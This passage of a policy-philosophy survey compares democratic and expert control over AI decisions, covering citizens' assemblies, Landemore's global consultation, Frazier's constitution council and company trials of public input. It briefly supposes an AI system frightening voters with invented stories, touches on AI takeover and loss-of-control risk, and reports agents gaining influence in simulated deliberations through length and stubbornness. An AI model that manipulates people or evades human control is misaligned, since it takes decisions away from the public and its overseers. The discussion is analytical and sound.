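### Making equality depend on evidence

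Some defenders of democracy think Estlund concedes too much by making accuracy part of the case for it. Kiik's *Knowledge and Democracy* (2023) describes several of them, including Nadia Urbinati, Maria Paula Saffon and Carlo Invernizzi-Accetti. They want legitimacy to come from fair procedures. Urbinati argues that treating politics as a search for truth disfigures democracy. Invernizzi-Accetti argues that it makes a person's commitment to democracy contingent, since another system might prove more accurate.

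Suppose a country gives everyone a vote only because votes have a better record than expert panels. If a new study found that the panels did better, the country would lose its reason for equal votes, even though nothing about its citizens had changed. The same reasoning would favour handing decisions to an AI system that became more accurate than any group of people.

Thomas Christiano's argument from equality does not have this problem. He holds that democracy publicly treats people as equals, so someone who disobeys a democratic law because he trusts his own judgement is treating himself "like a god or the others like children" (quoted by Brennan on Bleeding Heart Libertarians). On this account, whether the law binds him does not depend on how accurate crowds are.

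Proceduralists can also reply to Estlund's coin-toss argument that a toss gives everyone an equal chance of getting their way but gives nobody a say, which they can value whether or not citizens judge well. This reply is convincing when the options are about equally good, but much less so when one of them leads to disaster. Estlund also argues elsewhere that even people who claim a right not to live under unequal rule need to address accuracy.

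Kiik proposes a compromise in which democracy needs some accuracy to be justified, but accuracy alone is not enough. Evidence that experts do slightly better would then be no reason to abolish equal votes, because equality would still count in favour of keeping them. The case for equal votes would still depend partly on evidence, but only evidence of outright failure, such as democracies doing worse than chance, would be a serious problem for it.

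### Deferring to an assembly

These disputes mostly concern votes in which everyone can take part. Landemore would give power to an assembly chosen by lottery. Cristina Lafont raises a further difficulty with this in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). When an assembly first meets, its members think roughly as the public does. After weeks of hearing evidence, many change their minds. The assembly is meant to produce such changes, but they also mean that its conclusions no longer match what other citizens think.

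Suppose that 40% of an assembly favours a pause in AI development at the start and 70% at the end. If the pause then becomes law, most citizens have to obey a decision they oppose, and they have not heard the arguments that persuaded the members. Lafont objects that this requires them to defer blindly to people they do not control, and that it bypasses the public much as rule by experts does. She argues that the only legitimate route is the longer one of persuading fellow citizens, and that assemblies can help by giving advice or by starting a debate that others have neglected.

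A lottery avoids the insult of an exam, because being selected by lot doesn't imply that someone is wiser than their neighbours. An assembly chosen this way should pass Estlund's test more easily than an expert panel. But its members can claim to decide more accurately than the public only if they have become better informed, so Lafont's comparison with experts is fair. A referendum on the assembly's proposal would give everyone a say, but most voters would not have deliberated, so some of the accuracy might be lost.

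### Who should choose an AI system's values

Steingrüber and Baum examine similar arguments about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as they should. Engineers need techniques for building rules into a system, but somebody also has to choose the rules. An epistocratic approach takes them from moral theories or experts in ethics, while a democratic approach takes them from the people the system affects. Training a model on thousands of human judgements is not democratic in itself, since experts could supply the judgements.

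The paper distinguishes two kinds of reason for the democratic approach. The approach might produce better rules, because people know their own interests or because large groups find correct answers. It might also avoid illegitimate authority or coercion, which would be wrong however good the rules were. Reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether value questions have correct answers, so nobody can justify imposing a set of rules by proving them right. Supporters of the democratic approach hope to justify the rules by giving everyone a say in them.

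The jury theorem assumes that one option is correct, so someone who favours democracy because there may be no right answer can't take for granted that a majority will find one. A democrat could reply that if value questions have correct answers, a large vote may find them, and if they don't, a vote is at least fair. But a large vote is likely to find correct answers only if voters are more often right than wrong about values.

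Steingrüber and Baum also doubt that avoiding coercion is enough to justify the democratic approach. An AI assistant that refuses to order meat does not coerce its owner if she can easily use a different assistant or go to the shop. Experts could therefore set the rules without coercing anyone, as long as people could choose between systems with different values. Experts could also use a decision rule for moral uncertainty, which weights each moral theory by its probability and picks the option with the best total. Supporters of the democratic approach have to justify their own voting rules before a vote can justify anything else. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too few rules to regulate an AI system effectively.

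Steingrüber and Baum conclude that either approach alone may be insufficient. For at least some uses, they suggest combining expert judgement with targeted public input, along with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all share the same values. They leave open which questions should go to experts and which to the public. Their remedy of offering a choice of systems suits personal assistants better than decisions about the pace of AI development. Those decisions affect everyone, because nobody can avoid a catastrophe by switching to another product.

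### When accuracy and inclusion conflict

Step 4 is plausible in Estlund's modest form. Accuracy helps to explain why people should obey the result of a vote but not of a coin toss, and why they should obey it even when the vote is wrong. But accuracy does not authorise anyone to decide, so a panel with a perfect forecasting record would still need someone to give it power over a company's training runs. Accuracy also does not determine whom a decision binds. An assembly drawn from one country would not gain a right to govern companies in another by being better informed about AI.

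Suppose an expert panel would choose the right pace of AI development 80% of the time and a citizens' assembly 65%. Estlund would favour the assembly if qualified people could reject every way of choosing the panel. Pure proceduralists would favour it even if it were right only 45% of the time. Brennan would deny that the assembly's decision bound anyone if the assembly was incompetent. Someone who fears an irreversible mistake would want the panel's extra 15 percentage points of accuracy. Step 4 may give her a moral reason to accept the assembly's decision, but it doesn't show that the assembly serves her aim of avoiding such a mistake.

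The conflict is sharpest when a mistake would be permanent. A court can free a wrongly convicted prisoner, but nobody can reverse human extinction. Estlund's limits on binding decisions might therefore release people from obeying an assembly decision that was about to cause a catastrophe. But somebody would have to judge that the catastrophe was coming, and if experts could overrule the assembly whenever they foresaw one, they would have the final say after all.

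## Common ground between longtermist epistemics projects and participatory movements

People who fear an irreversible mistake about AI and people who demand a say over it can still work together if they want enough of the same things. Their writings show that they share many goals, though often for different reasons.

### Better judgement as protection against catastrophe

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published much of the recent longtermist work on collective reasoning. In its *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden says that the people or AI systems that make society's important decisions should have informed and unbiased beliefs. He reasons that hardly anyone powerful wants AI to seize control or humanity to die out, so most of the risk of either comes from "unforced errors". He would more than halve his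 estimate of the probability of an AI takeover if he expected people to judge the danger accurately.

Finnveden would therefore like AI's ability to understand and predict the world to improve faster than its ability to build new technology. He also wants AI to be better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. To check for misleading systems, evaluators could let people discuss a subject with an AI and then test those people on related topics. If the conversations made their answers systematically worse, the AI might be misleading them. He especially wants AI companies and governments to be well informed, but he thinks opposition parties may need the most powerful tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

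Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds tools for negotiating agreements and verifying treaties, which could help rivals agree to develop AI slowly enough to be confident that it is safe. It warns that similar tools could help cliques gain and keep power. It suggests that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk, the risk of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, should focus on speeding up useful AI applications. One attraction is that a team can usually do this on its own, while delaying a dangerous technology often requires consensus. Supporters of public control might see that as a drawback, since a private team would choose which tools society gets first.

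The tools in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) are closer to what those supporters want. One would answer a typed question with a probability as good as a top human forecaster's. Another would help a group find where its members agree and reach a decision that everyone can accept. A third would let people hold institutions to account without exposing sensitive information. In *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) hope that making trustworthiness easier to track would reward honesty, and so give humanity a better chance of handling advanced AI.

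In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". By this he means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving central authorities more power. He rejects central control even for the sake of safety, because he thinks central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. He cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he has also urged developers to plan how they will keep power from concentrating within their projects, just as they plan how to fund them.

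### Participation in shaping technology

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project to develop ways for the public to govern powerful technologies. The project rejects the supposed "trilemma" in which society must sacrifice progress, participation or safety to get the other two. Safety is one of its stated aims, but a technocracy that achieved safety by excluding the public would be a failure by its standards.

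*Plurality* (2024), by Audrey Tang and the economist Glen Weyl with many collaborators, is about technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. Tang and Weyl treat these differences as a resource and don't expect better information to remove them. They oppose letting either AI systems and a technical elite or private markets direct society. Tang's more recent proposal with Landemore goes beyond better tools and would give a citizens' assembly the power to decide.

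The two sides already recommend some of the same tools. Buterin and Tang both favour pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and see which ones appeal to otherwise opposed groups. Buterin also praises Community Notes, which adds context to a misleading social media post when people who usually disagree find the note helpful. Forethought would like something similar "for everything".

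### The argument that the field itself needs democracy

The most direct attempt to join the two causes came from within existential risk studies. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that a small and unusual group of researchers had built its own values into its account of existential risk. The paper calls the dominant view the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest possible sum of well-being; and a strong form of longtermism.

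Few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp object that relying on one unusual view is risky when nobody is certain about the morality or the facts, though they do not claim that such a view must be false.

These values affect what researchers count as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to reach technological maturity. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would therefore be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. The values can also affect which remedies researchers recommend. Cremer and Kemp note that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* recommends research into safe advanced AI rather than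 delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. That criticism is less apt now that 80,000 Hours calls for public pressure to slow AI down.

Cremer and Kemp also object to so few people having privileged influence over the fate of the species. They borrow Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that holds decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. In the book version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the dominant approach matches the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

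These two complaints call for different remedies. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* argues that where evidence is sparse, researchers should hedge by pursuing several lines of inquiry. Recruiting people with different assumptions would help, but they could all be academics who were neither elected nor drawn by lot, so the field might judge better without being any more democratic. Conversely, giving the public a vote on policy would not by itself supply the missing hypotheses.

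Cremer says in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, that the paper went through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, and that some people tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. In the replies, the philosopher William MacAskill offered to help fund further criticism, and several funders said they would not punish critics.

Another reader called the paper poorly argued and complained that it ignored the case for developing protective technologies first and the difficulty of including future generations in democracy. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list unanswered questions and could not address every counterargument. Her reply is reasonable for a broad survey, but the objection about future generations remains, because a vote among the living is also unrepresentative if most of the people affected by a decision are not yet born.

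Public control of research money might also deprive neglected causes of funding, since by definition few people support them. But a field can be democratised without replacing its experts or letting voters choose its grants. National citizens' assemblies on climate change, for example, have left scientific questions to scientists and debated policy responses.

### Assemblies for people not yet born

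In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), MacAskill and Tyler John argue that governments neglect the distant future partly because politicians face short-term incentives. Their proposed reforms include "futures assemblies", which are citizens' assemblies explicitly mandated to represent the interests of future generations, and a legislative house with the same purpose. Members chosen by lottery don't have to win re-election, so they have less reason to prefer policies that bring quick benefits.

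The proposal gives longtermists a reason to support sortition that does not depend on crounds being wiser than experts. But future people cannot choose, correct or dismiss these representatives. The representatives would have to guess what people living centuries later will want, and could easily mistake their own hopes for theirs.

The mandate also partly settles how much people today should give up for the future. An ordinary assembly could debate that question, but members of a futures assembly would be instructed from the start to take the future's side. John and MacAskill could reply that today's voters already make decisions for future people, and that nobody currently has the job of speaking for them. This reply is strongest if the assembly only advises. If it could block laws, citizens could fairly ask who gave it a mandate they had no chance to reject.

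### Which goals the two sides share

The table compares the usual reasons on each side, although individuals differ.

| Goal | Longtermist epistemics projects | Participatory movements |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate shared beliefs | A means to avoiding catastrophe | A means to choosing well together |
| Resistance to manipulation | Mainly a means | Valuable for its own sake |
| Limits on concentrated power | Mainly a means | Valuable for their own sake |
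| Considered public judgement | A means, if it improves decisions | Valuable for its own sake |
| Protection of future people | Valuable for its own sake | A goal if the public adopts it |

Accurate beliefs are the easiest goal for longtermст epistemics projects and participatory movements to share. Finnveden values them because they help people avoid disasters and think more clearly about morality. A citizens' assembly needs them too, because members who misunderstand a policy may vote for something that defeats their own aims. The two groups can work together on fact-checking even if they disagree about what people should do with the facts.

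Longtermists and participatory movements could disagree about manipulation that leads people to the right answer. Suppose an AI system frightens voters with invented stories until they support a safety law that would prevent a disaster. A participatory movement would object that the system had taken away the voters' chance to decide for themselves. Someone who cared only about the outcome would have to weigh the benefits of the law against the damage to later decisions. In practice, longtermists have strong reasons to oppose such a system, because the same techniques could persuade people to trust a dangerous AI. Finnveden wants AI to be better at defending truth than falsehood, but this would not completely satisfy a participatory movement, since a system could still manipulate people into believing something true.

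Longtermists and participatory movements share more concern about concentrated power than the usual picture of longtermists as technocrats suggests. Forethought also works on extreme concentrations of power, including AI-assisted coups. One longtermist reason to fear a coup is that its leaders might stay in power permanently and make irreversible mistakes. For participatory movements, unaccountable rule is wrong even when the rulers are wise and their rule is temporary. Buterin belongs partly to both groups, because he values people's freedom to shape their own lives as well as their safety.

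Both sides can also support more careful public judgement, but they may want it at different times. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes first reducing existential risk to a low level and then holding a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion about what humanity should become. Cremer and Kemp reply that the discussion of values cannot wait until then, because deciding which risks to reduce already involves choosing between values. They grant that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. On questions beyond that, participatory movements want the discussion before the risky decisions are made.

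A poll alone is also not enough for careful judgement. Buterin cites a study in which people offered about 80 dollars to save birds, whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. In his own scheme for funding public projects, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a particular result. Each juror answers a small random sample of the questions, and anyone may submit an AI model to predict the remaining answers. The scheme then combines the models to best fit the jurors' answers. Both sides could find this attractive, because people supply the judgements and AI extends them to far more cases than a jury could consider.

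Longtermists and participatory movements are most likely to conflict over future people. Longtermists start from a duty to them, while participatory movements start from the people who can take part now. These movements may well care about their descendants, but they would normally let the public decide how much to sacrifice for them.

### Tools, institutions and final authority

Longtermist epistemics projects and participatory movements can agree to different degrees. They may use the same tools, support the same institutions, or accept the same body as the final authority, and each of these requires more agreement than the one before.

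Suppose a citizens' assembly has to decide whether companies must wait 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. A forecasting tool estimates that the chance of a permanent loss of control is 3% without the wait and 2% with it. Members can ask how the tool reached these figures and how the figures would change if evaluators had more staff. Longtermists would like the assembly to use this evidence, and a participatory movement would be glad that ordinary citizens had access to it, so the two groups could pay for the tool together.

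They could also agree to set up the assembly. Longtermists might expect its members to study the evidence more patiently than politicians, while supporters of participation would value having citizens decide. If the members accepted both figures but voted 60 to 40 against the wait because it would delay new medicines, someone who treats the assembly as the final authority would say it had used the forecast properly. A longtermist might say that no medicine was worth an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of losing the whole future, and ask a regulator to impose the wait anyway. The two would still agree about the tool and the forecast, but they would disagree about who should make the final decision.

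A tool can also acquire authority that nobody meant to give it. If members always follow forecasts they can't check, whoever designs the tool and chooses its questions will largely make the decision. Finnveden suggests letting institutions with different political affiliations verify how trustworthy an AI's methods are. This would make hidden bias less likely, but members would still need to decide how much risk to accept.

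Buterin's plan for an emergency pause raises the same issue. He suggests fitting industrial AI chips with a lock that stops them working unless three major international bodies all sign an approval each week. He wants to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous. The lock would treat every company and country alike, which should appeal to people who distrust central control. But any one body could stop the chips by refusing to sign, so a participatory movement would want to know who appointed the three bodies and whether the public could replace them.

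### When an assembly chooses the greater risk

A difference of one percentage point leaves room for doubt about who is right. The conflict is harder to resolve if longtermist analysts believe that refusing to wait raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 10%, and the assembly still votes against waiting after hearing balanced evidence and understanding the analysts' case.

Under the principles of participatory movements, the analysts should accept the result and keep arguing. They may publish their evidence, criticise the members' reasoning and ask for another vote if new facts emerge, but they may not work around the assembly simply because they lost. The same principles also provide grounds for reconsidering, because a catastrophe would affect people in countries that had no seats in the assembly and would leave later generations with nothing to decide. A movement that values everyone's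 say therefore has its own reason to prefer reversible decisions, though this does not give the analysts a veto.

Under longtermist principles, the analysts should first check whether they are wrong. If the members doubted the 10% estimate, their vote is some evidence against it, though perhaps not much on a technical risk question. If they accepted the estimate and thought the risk worth taking, their vote is little evidence of how dangerous AI is. But it shows that careful people can weigh the benefits and dangers differently, which matters to anyone who is uncertain about values.

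The analysts must also consider the harm that defying the assembly could do. Others with worse judgement might follow their example, and the public might stop trusting safety warnings. Cremer and Kemp warn that fear of extinction is an ideal excuse for emergency powers. They point out that the nuclear threat led the United States to let one person order an attack, which made the country less democratic and not necessarily safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after accounting for the severity and size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and a 90-day wait is a much milder measure than emergency rule. Still, it is a reason not to assume that overriding the public makes people safer.

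Many longtermists would find these drawbacks reason enough to obey, and others accept moral limits on what they may do even to prevent a disaster. But someone who judges actions only by their expected results has no independent reason to obey. If she still thought, after weighing every drawback, that obeying was far more dangerous, her principles would require her to resist. She might begin by asking companies to wait voluntarily, since the assembly only refused to make the wait compulsory. If the assembly had instead ordered companies to release a model that she thought could cause a catastrophe, following her own judgement would mean asking them to disobey.

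It is best to agree on who decides before the vote takes place. Finnveden observes that people may more readily support a new method of finding the truth while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, and may oppose it once they learn that it won't. The same could happen with an assembly on AI. Many longtermists share the public's view that AI is advancing too quickly, so an assembly that voted to slow it down would please both sides, but it wouldn't test whether either would accept a decision it disliked.

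## Proposals and trials of public decision-making on AI

In 2026 several writers proposed bodies through which the public could make decisions about AI, and AI companies have been trying smaller forms of public input since 2022. A trial can show that the public gives better answers only if somebody measures those answers by something other than the participants' approval. It can add legitimacy if the people bound by a decision had a real say in it, but participants' satisfaction is evidence only of perceived legitimacy. Many trials show only that organisers can recruit people, run the software and produce a document.

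### Landemore's plan for a global consultation

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposed that AI companies consult the world through their existing chatbots. OpenAI reported a billion monthly users in June, and Google and Meta report similar numbers. A language model would ask users what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Within months, the leading models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution for AI. The draft could record regional disagreements, for instance if Western respondents put personal privacy first while African and Indian respondents cared more about economic development and national control of data.

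In the second stage, people would discuss the draft with one another online in real time, with AI systems facilitating, and could correct its reasoning or replace its recommendations. In the third stage, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. These would feed into a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation within international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

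Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that AI should be governed through citizens chosen by lot. Landemore still thinks that if the world has a few years to spare, it should deliberate in person, in as many countries as possible. She would rather not start with chatbots, but her plan begins with them, as the fastest stage, so that something will exist if time runs out.

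Her case relies mostly on consent. She thinks people deserve a say in a technology that will disrupt their lives, and her central question, what AI is for, is a question about values. She relies less on accuracy, though she expects a wider range of people to notice what a narrower one would miss, and she cites an experiment in which public input made a model less biased.

The first stage has a problem with consent too. A billion users are about an eighth of humanity, and they have all chosen to use a chatbot. If 60% of them wanted faster development and 40% of everyone else did, a survey of every user would find 60% support, while support worldwide would be about 43%. A random sample of a thousand people worldwide would come much closer to that figure.

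Landemore grants that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion rather than discarding the documents. But that correction took generations, and she wants to hurry because AI may not leave that much time.

The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. She expects countries that refused to take part to face consequences, such as losing access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. An earlier idea of hers would have given citizens more direct power. According to Democracy Without Borders, she and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing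 the board's appointed members with one.

### Pacing AI as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang's September essay addresses a narrower problem, which is that companies and governments that would like to slow down may not dare to go first. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter chases the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. Here the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing on.

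A made-up example shows how trust changes the decision. Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 6, slowing down while its rival races at 0, and racing at 4 whatever the rival does. If it thinks the rival is 50% likely to slow down, slowing down is worth 3 on average, so it races. If it thinks the rival is 90% likely to slow down, slowing down is worth 5.4, so it does so voluntarily. A voluntary slowdown is harder with more rivals. If the company has five and thinks each is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only 59%. Slowing down is then worth about 3.5, so the company races.

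Landemore and Tang see the race between companies as one such game inside another, the race between the United States and China. The fear that China will win if America slows down is the main argument against binding rules for American companies, so ending the race between countries would also remove an excuse for the race among those companies.

On this view, the players lack assurance that the others are keeping to the pace. They need a way to verify this and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But the companies would engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government would have little reason to trust them. Landemore and Tang look instead to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and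 national governments.

This argument depends less on the wisdom of crowds than Landemore's earlier work does. An assembly no more accurate than a panel of experts could still reassure rivals if they all believed that none of them controlled it. This independence better qualifies an assembly to choose a pace for AI development than to check that everyone keeps to it, because its members could not tell from their own knowledge whether a company was secretly training a larger model. They would have to rely on evaluators, and a government that distrusted the evaluators might not be reassured by the assembly's conclusions.

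Accuracy also matters because assurance works only if the race is a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the others do. If racing were worth 8 to the company when its rival held back, the company would race even if it trusted the rival completely. Landemore and Tang reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race because a lead won by racing might ruin everyone, including the leader.

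However, the likelihood of that ruin is a technical question about risk. If a safe lead is worth 10 and a disaster 0, the expected value of racing is 4 when the chance of disaster is 60%, but 8 when it is 20%. Assurance about its rivals would not be enough to persuade a government that believed the 20% figure, because fear of them would not be its only reason to race.

### A council to choose AI constitutions

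The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a body with a smaller task and a more definite legal effect. AI companies write constitutions for their models, setting out the values and rules the models should follow. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 Americans chosen by lot select three constitutions. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to be eligible for federal contracts. They could give up those contracts, and still offer models trained to other standards elsewhere.

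Council members would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select constitutions rather than write them, at least at first, though later councils could amend the ones they inherited. Candidate constitutions could come from companies, research organisations, or members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would test how models behaved under each constitution. If new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could call the Council back and suggest amendments.

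Frazier bases his argument on consent. He thinks people who live with the consequences of a model's values should have some part in choosing them, and that companies that ignore this could provoke a mass movement against AI. He does not try to show that 100 citizens would choose better constitutions than a company's staff, and he leaves safety testing to CAISI.

The public has a good claim to decide what its own government buys. The claim is weaker if the standard spreads, as Frazier expects, to large firms and other private users. American models also have many users abroad, who could never be drawn for the Council.

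People outside the Council could also limit its choice. If most submissions came from AI companies, members might have to pick from documents that all included whatever suited the industry. Experts from government and industry would also compile the training material.

The voting rule would matter too. If 60 members preferred one type of constitution and 40 another, and the Council filled each of the three places by majority vote, the 60 could fill all of them. A proportional rule would give the other 40 one place.

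People who distrust politicians and companies don't necessarily support a council of this kind, either. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts, rather than the federal government or the industry, to deal with limits on AI.

### What AI companies have tried

Companies have already asked the public about AI several times. The table gives the main trials that Landemore describes.

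| Trial | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, forum on cyberbullying, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Supplied principles for a chatbot |
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants | Built prototype methods of gathering public input |
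| Meta, forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Discussed matters such as chatbots' openness with users and how long to keep data |
| Anthropic, user interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer how they use AI and what they hope for from it |

Collective Constitutional AI is the only one of these trials that directly tested whether public input improved a model. Participants used pol.is to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. They compared this model with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic wrote. According to the original paper, the model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age, religion and disability. It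 did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

The bias results count as evidence of better answers because they do not depend on whether the participants liked the model. But the experiment compared only two constitutions, and Anthropic's staff might have done just as well if they had tried harder to prevent stereotyping. A model that stereotypes people less is also not necessarily safer in other ways.

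In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But a small internal team, with contributions from Claude itself and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026. Landemore objects that the company left out the tens of millions of people who use Claude, although its own trial had shown that it could consult the public. The 81,000 interviews took a single week, which makes lack of capacity an even less convincing excuse.

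OpenAI's grants produced methods for public decision-making but no decisions. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never led to anything close to what the company's reach would allow. OpenAI later surveyed about 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, and in 2025 it responded by changing parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes their intended behaviour. The company chose which suggestions to accept, so the participants had only an advisory role.

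Meta's forums show that thousands of people in many countries can hold organised discussions online. Landemore thinks they prove that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she calls the later ones "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" and wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution. She does not name any Meta policy that changed because of them.

### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

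Public authorities can offer participants a route to legislation, which companies have not offered. In 2024 Taiwan held an assembly on online scams that used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. According to Tang, who helped to convene it, the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what should be done, then chose 447 people who matched the wider population. They deliberated at tables of ten, and a proposal went forward only if its supporters could convince the rest of their table. AI systems facilitated the discussions but did not take part in the argument.

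A Taiwanese language model then combined the proposals from 44 rooms into one package. Tang reports that 85% of the assembly agreed with it and that the other 15% said they could live with it. Several parties in the legislature then supported the package, and within a year the number of advertisements impersonating people had fallen by 94%.

That fall measures success independently of what the members thought of their own work. But it does not show that the members chose better than officials would have, since a law drafted by experts might have worked just as well. The case was also unusually easy for public judgement, because almost everyone wants fewer fraudulent advertisements and the results appeared within a year.

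### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps people with different opinions write a joint statement. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements and predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects the one with the highest predicted ranking across the group. The members then criticise that statement, and the model revises it. In experiments that DeepMind researchers published in 2024, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time.

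These experiments measured agreement, not correctness. If all five members of a group believed that present AI systems cannot deceive anyone, they would probably welcome a clear statement saying so. Agreement is still useful for finding out what people can accept, and a mediator who brings opponents together may make a decision easier to enforce. But people can agree on a statement because it is vague, then disagree again once someone has to apply it.

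The machine has influenced other proposals. Frazier cites it as a sign that large-scale deliberation is becoming practical. Michiel Bakker, one of the researchers who built it, suggested the global AI constitution that Landemore has taken up. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a related system called Habermolt, built in Singapore, in which an AI agent learns a user's views and defends them in online debates. The user can read what the agent said and correct it. Tang has become one of Habermolt's most active users.

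### Agents that deliberate for people

Agents of this kind could let people take part in far more discussions than they have time for. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They recruited Americans to match the national population on age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 746 of them.

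Each participant divided a budget among four priorities for each of three topics. On AI and privacy, for example, one priority was limiting government surveillance. Participants tried three ways of reaching a decision, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

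Participants rated their own discussion 7.6 on a ten-point scale, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single model 6.1. They judged representation by an agent almost as fair as speaking for themselves, and the small difference could have been due to chance. The agents closed 68% of the gap between the single model and direct discussion on a separate satisfaction questionnaire, but only a little over half of it on the ten-point scale.

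The study therefore offers evidence of perceived legitimacy. It could not show that agents reach better decisions, because there is no correct way to divide a budget between surveillance limits and data ownership. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but none of them had talked to another person in the study.

A second experiment, which ran nearly 6,000 simulated deliberations with AI-generated characters in place of human participants, gives more reason for concern. The researchers varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the group's final budget came to what each character had wanted. If a character wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, an equal split would score 80 out of 100, because a fifth of the money would go to priorities other than the ones that character had chosen for it.

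Agents had more influence when instructed to write at greater length or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later or stated their preferences in numbers. Influence also varied with the underlying model, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most. Telling agents to rely on logical argument rather than on stories and emotion made no significant difference.

Deliberation is supposed to improve decisions by giving better arguments more weight. In this experiment, length and stubbornness helped an agent, but a more analytical style did not. The researchers did not measure how good the arguments were. Wealthier or more skilful users could exploit this by buying a more persuasive model or writing better instructions. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting each agent's number of turns but have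 not tested this.

### How language models can narrow the public's views

In several of these systems, a language model processes what people say before decision-makers read it. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent, and some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. The models also tended to reduce the world's moral diversity, so a constitution they wrote from a global consultation might reflect the outlook of one small part of the world.

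For example, a woman might tell an AI interviewer that no machine should advise the dying, because only God decides when a life ends. A model might record this as a concern about patients' autonomy. It would count her as a respondent but omit her reason, which may be one that nobody else would have given. In this way, a consultation with a billion people could give its readers fewer ideas than an assembly of 500 who speak for themselves. This is a serious problem for Landemore in particular, because she wants to include everyone partly for their different ways of thinking.

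*The Economist*'s evidence is indirect, however, because it comes from asking models for their own views. A secular model may still summarise a religious opinion faithfully, as a good human interpreter can. A direct test would compare summaries with what people originally said, or ask those people whether they recognise their opinions in the summaries.

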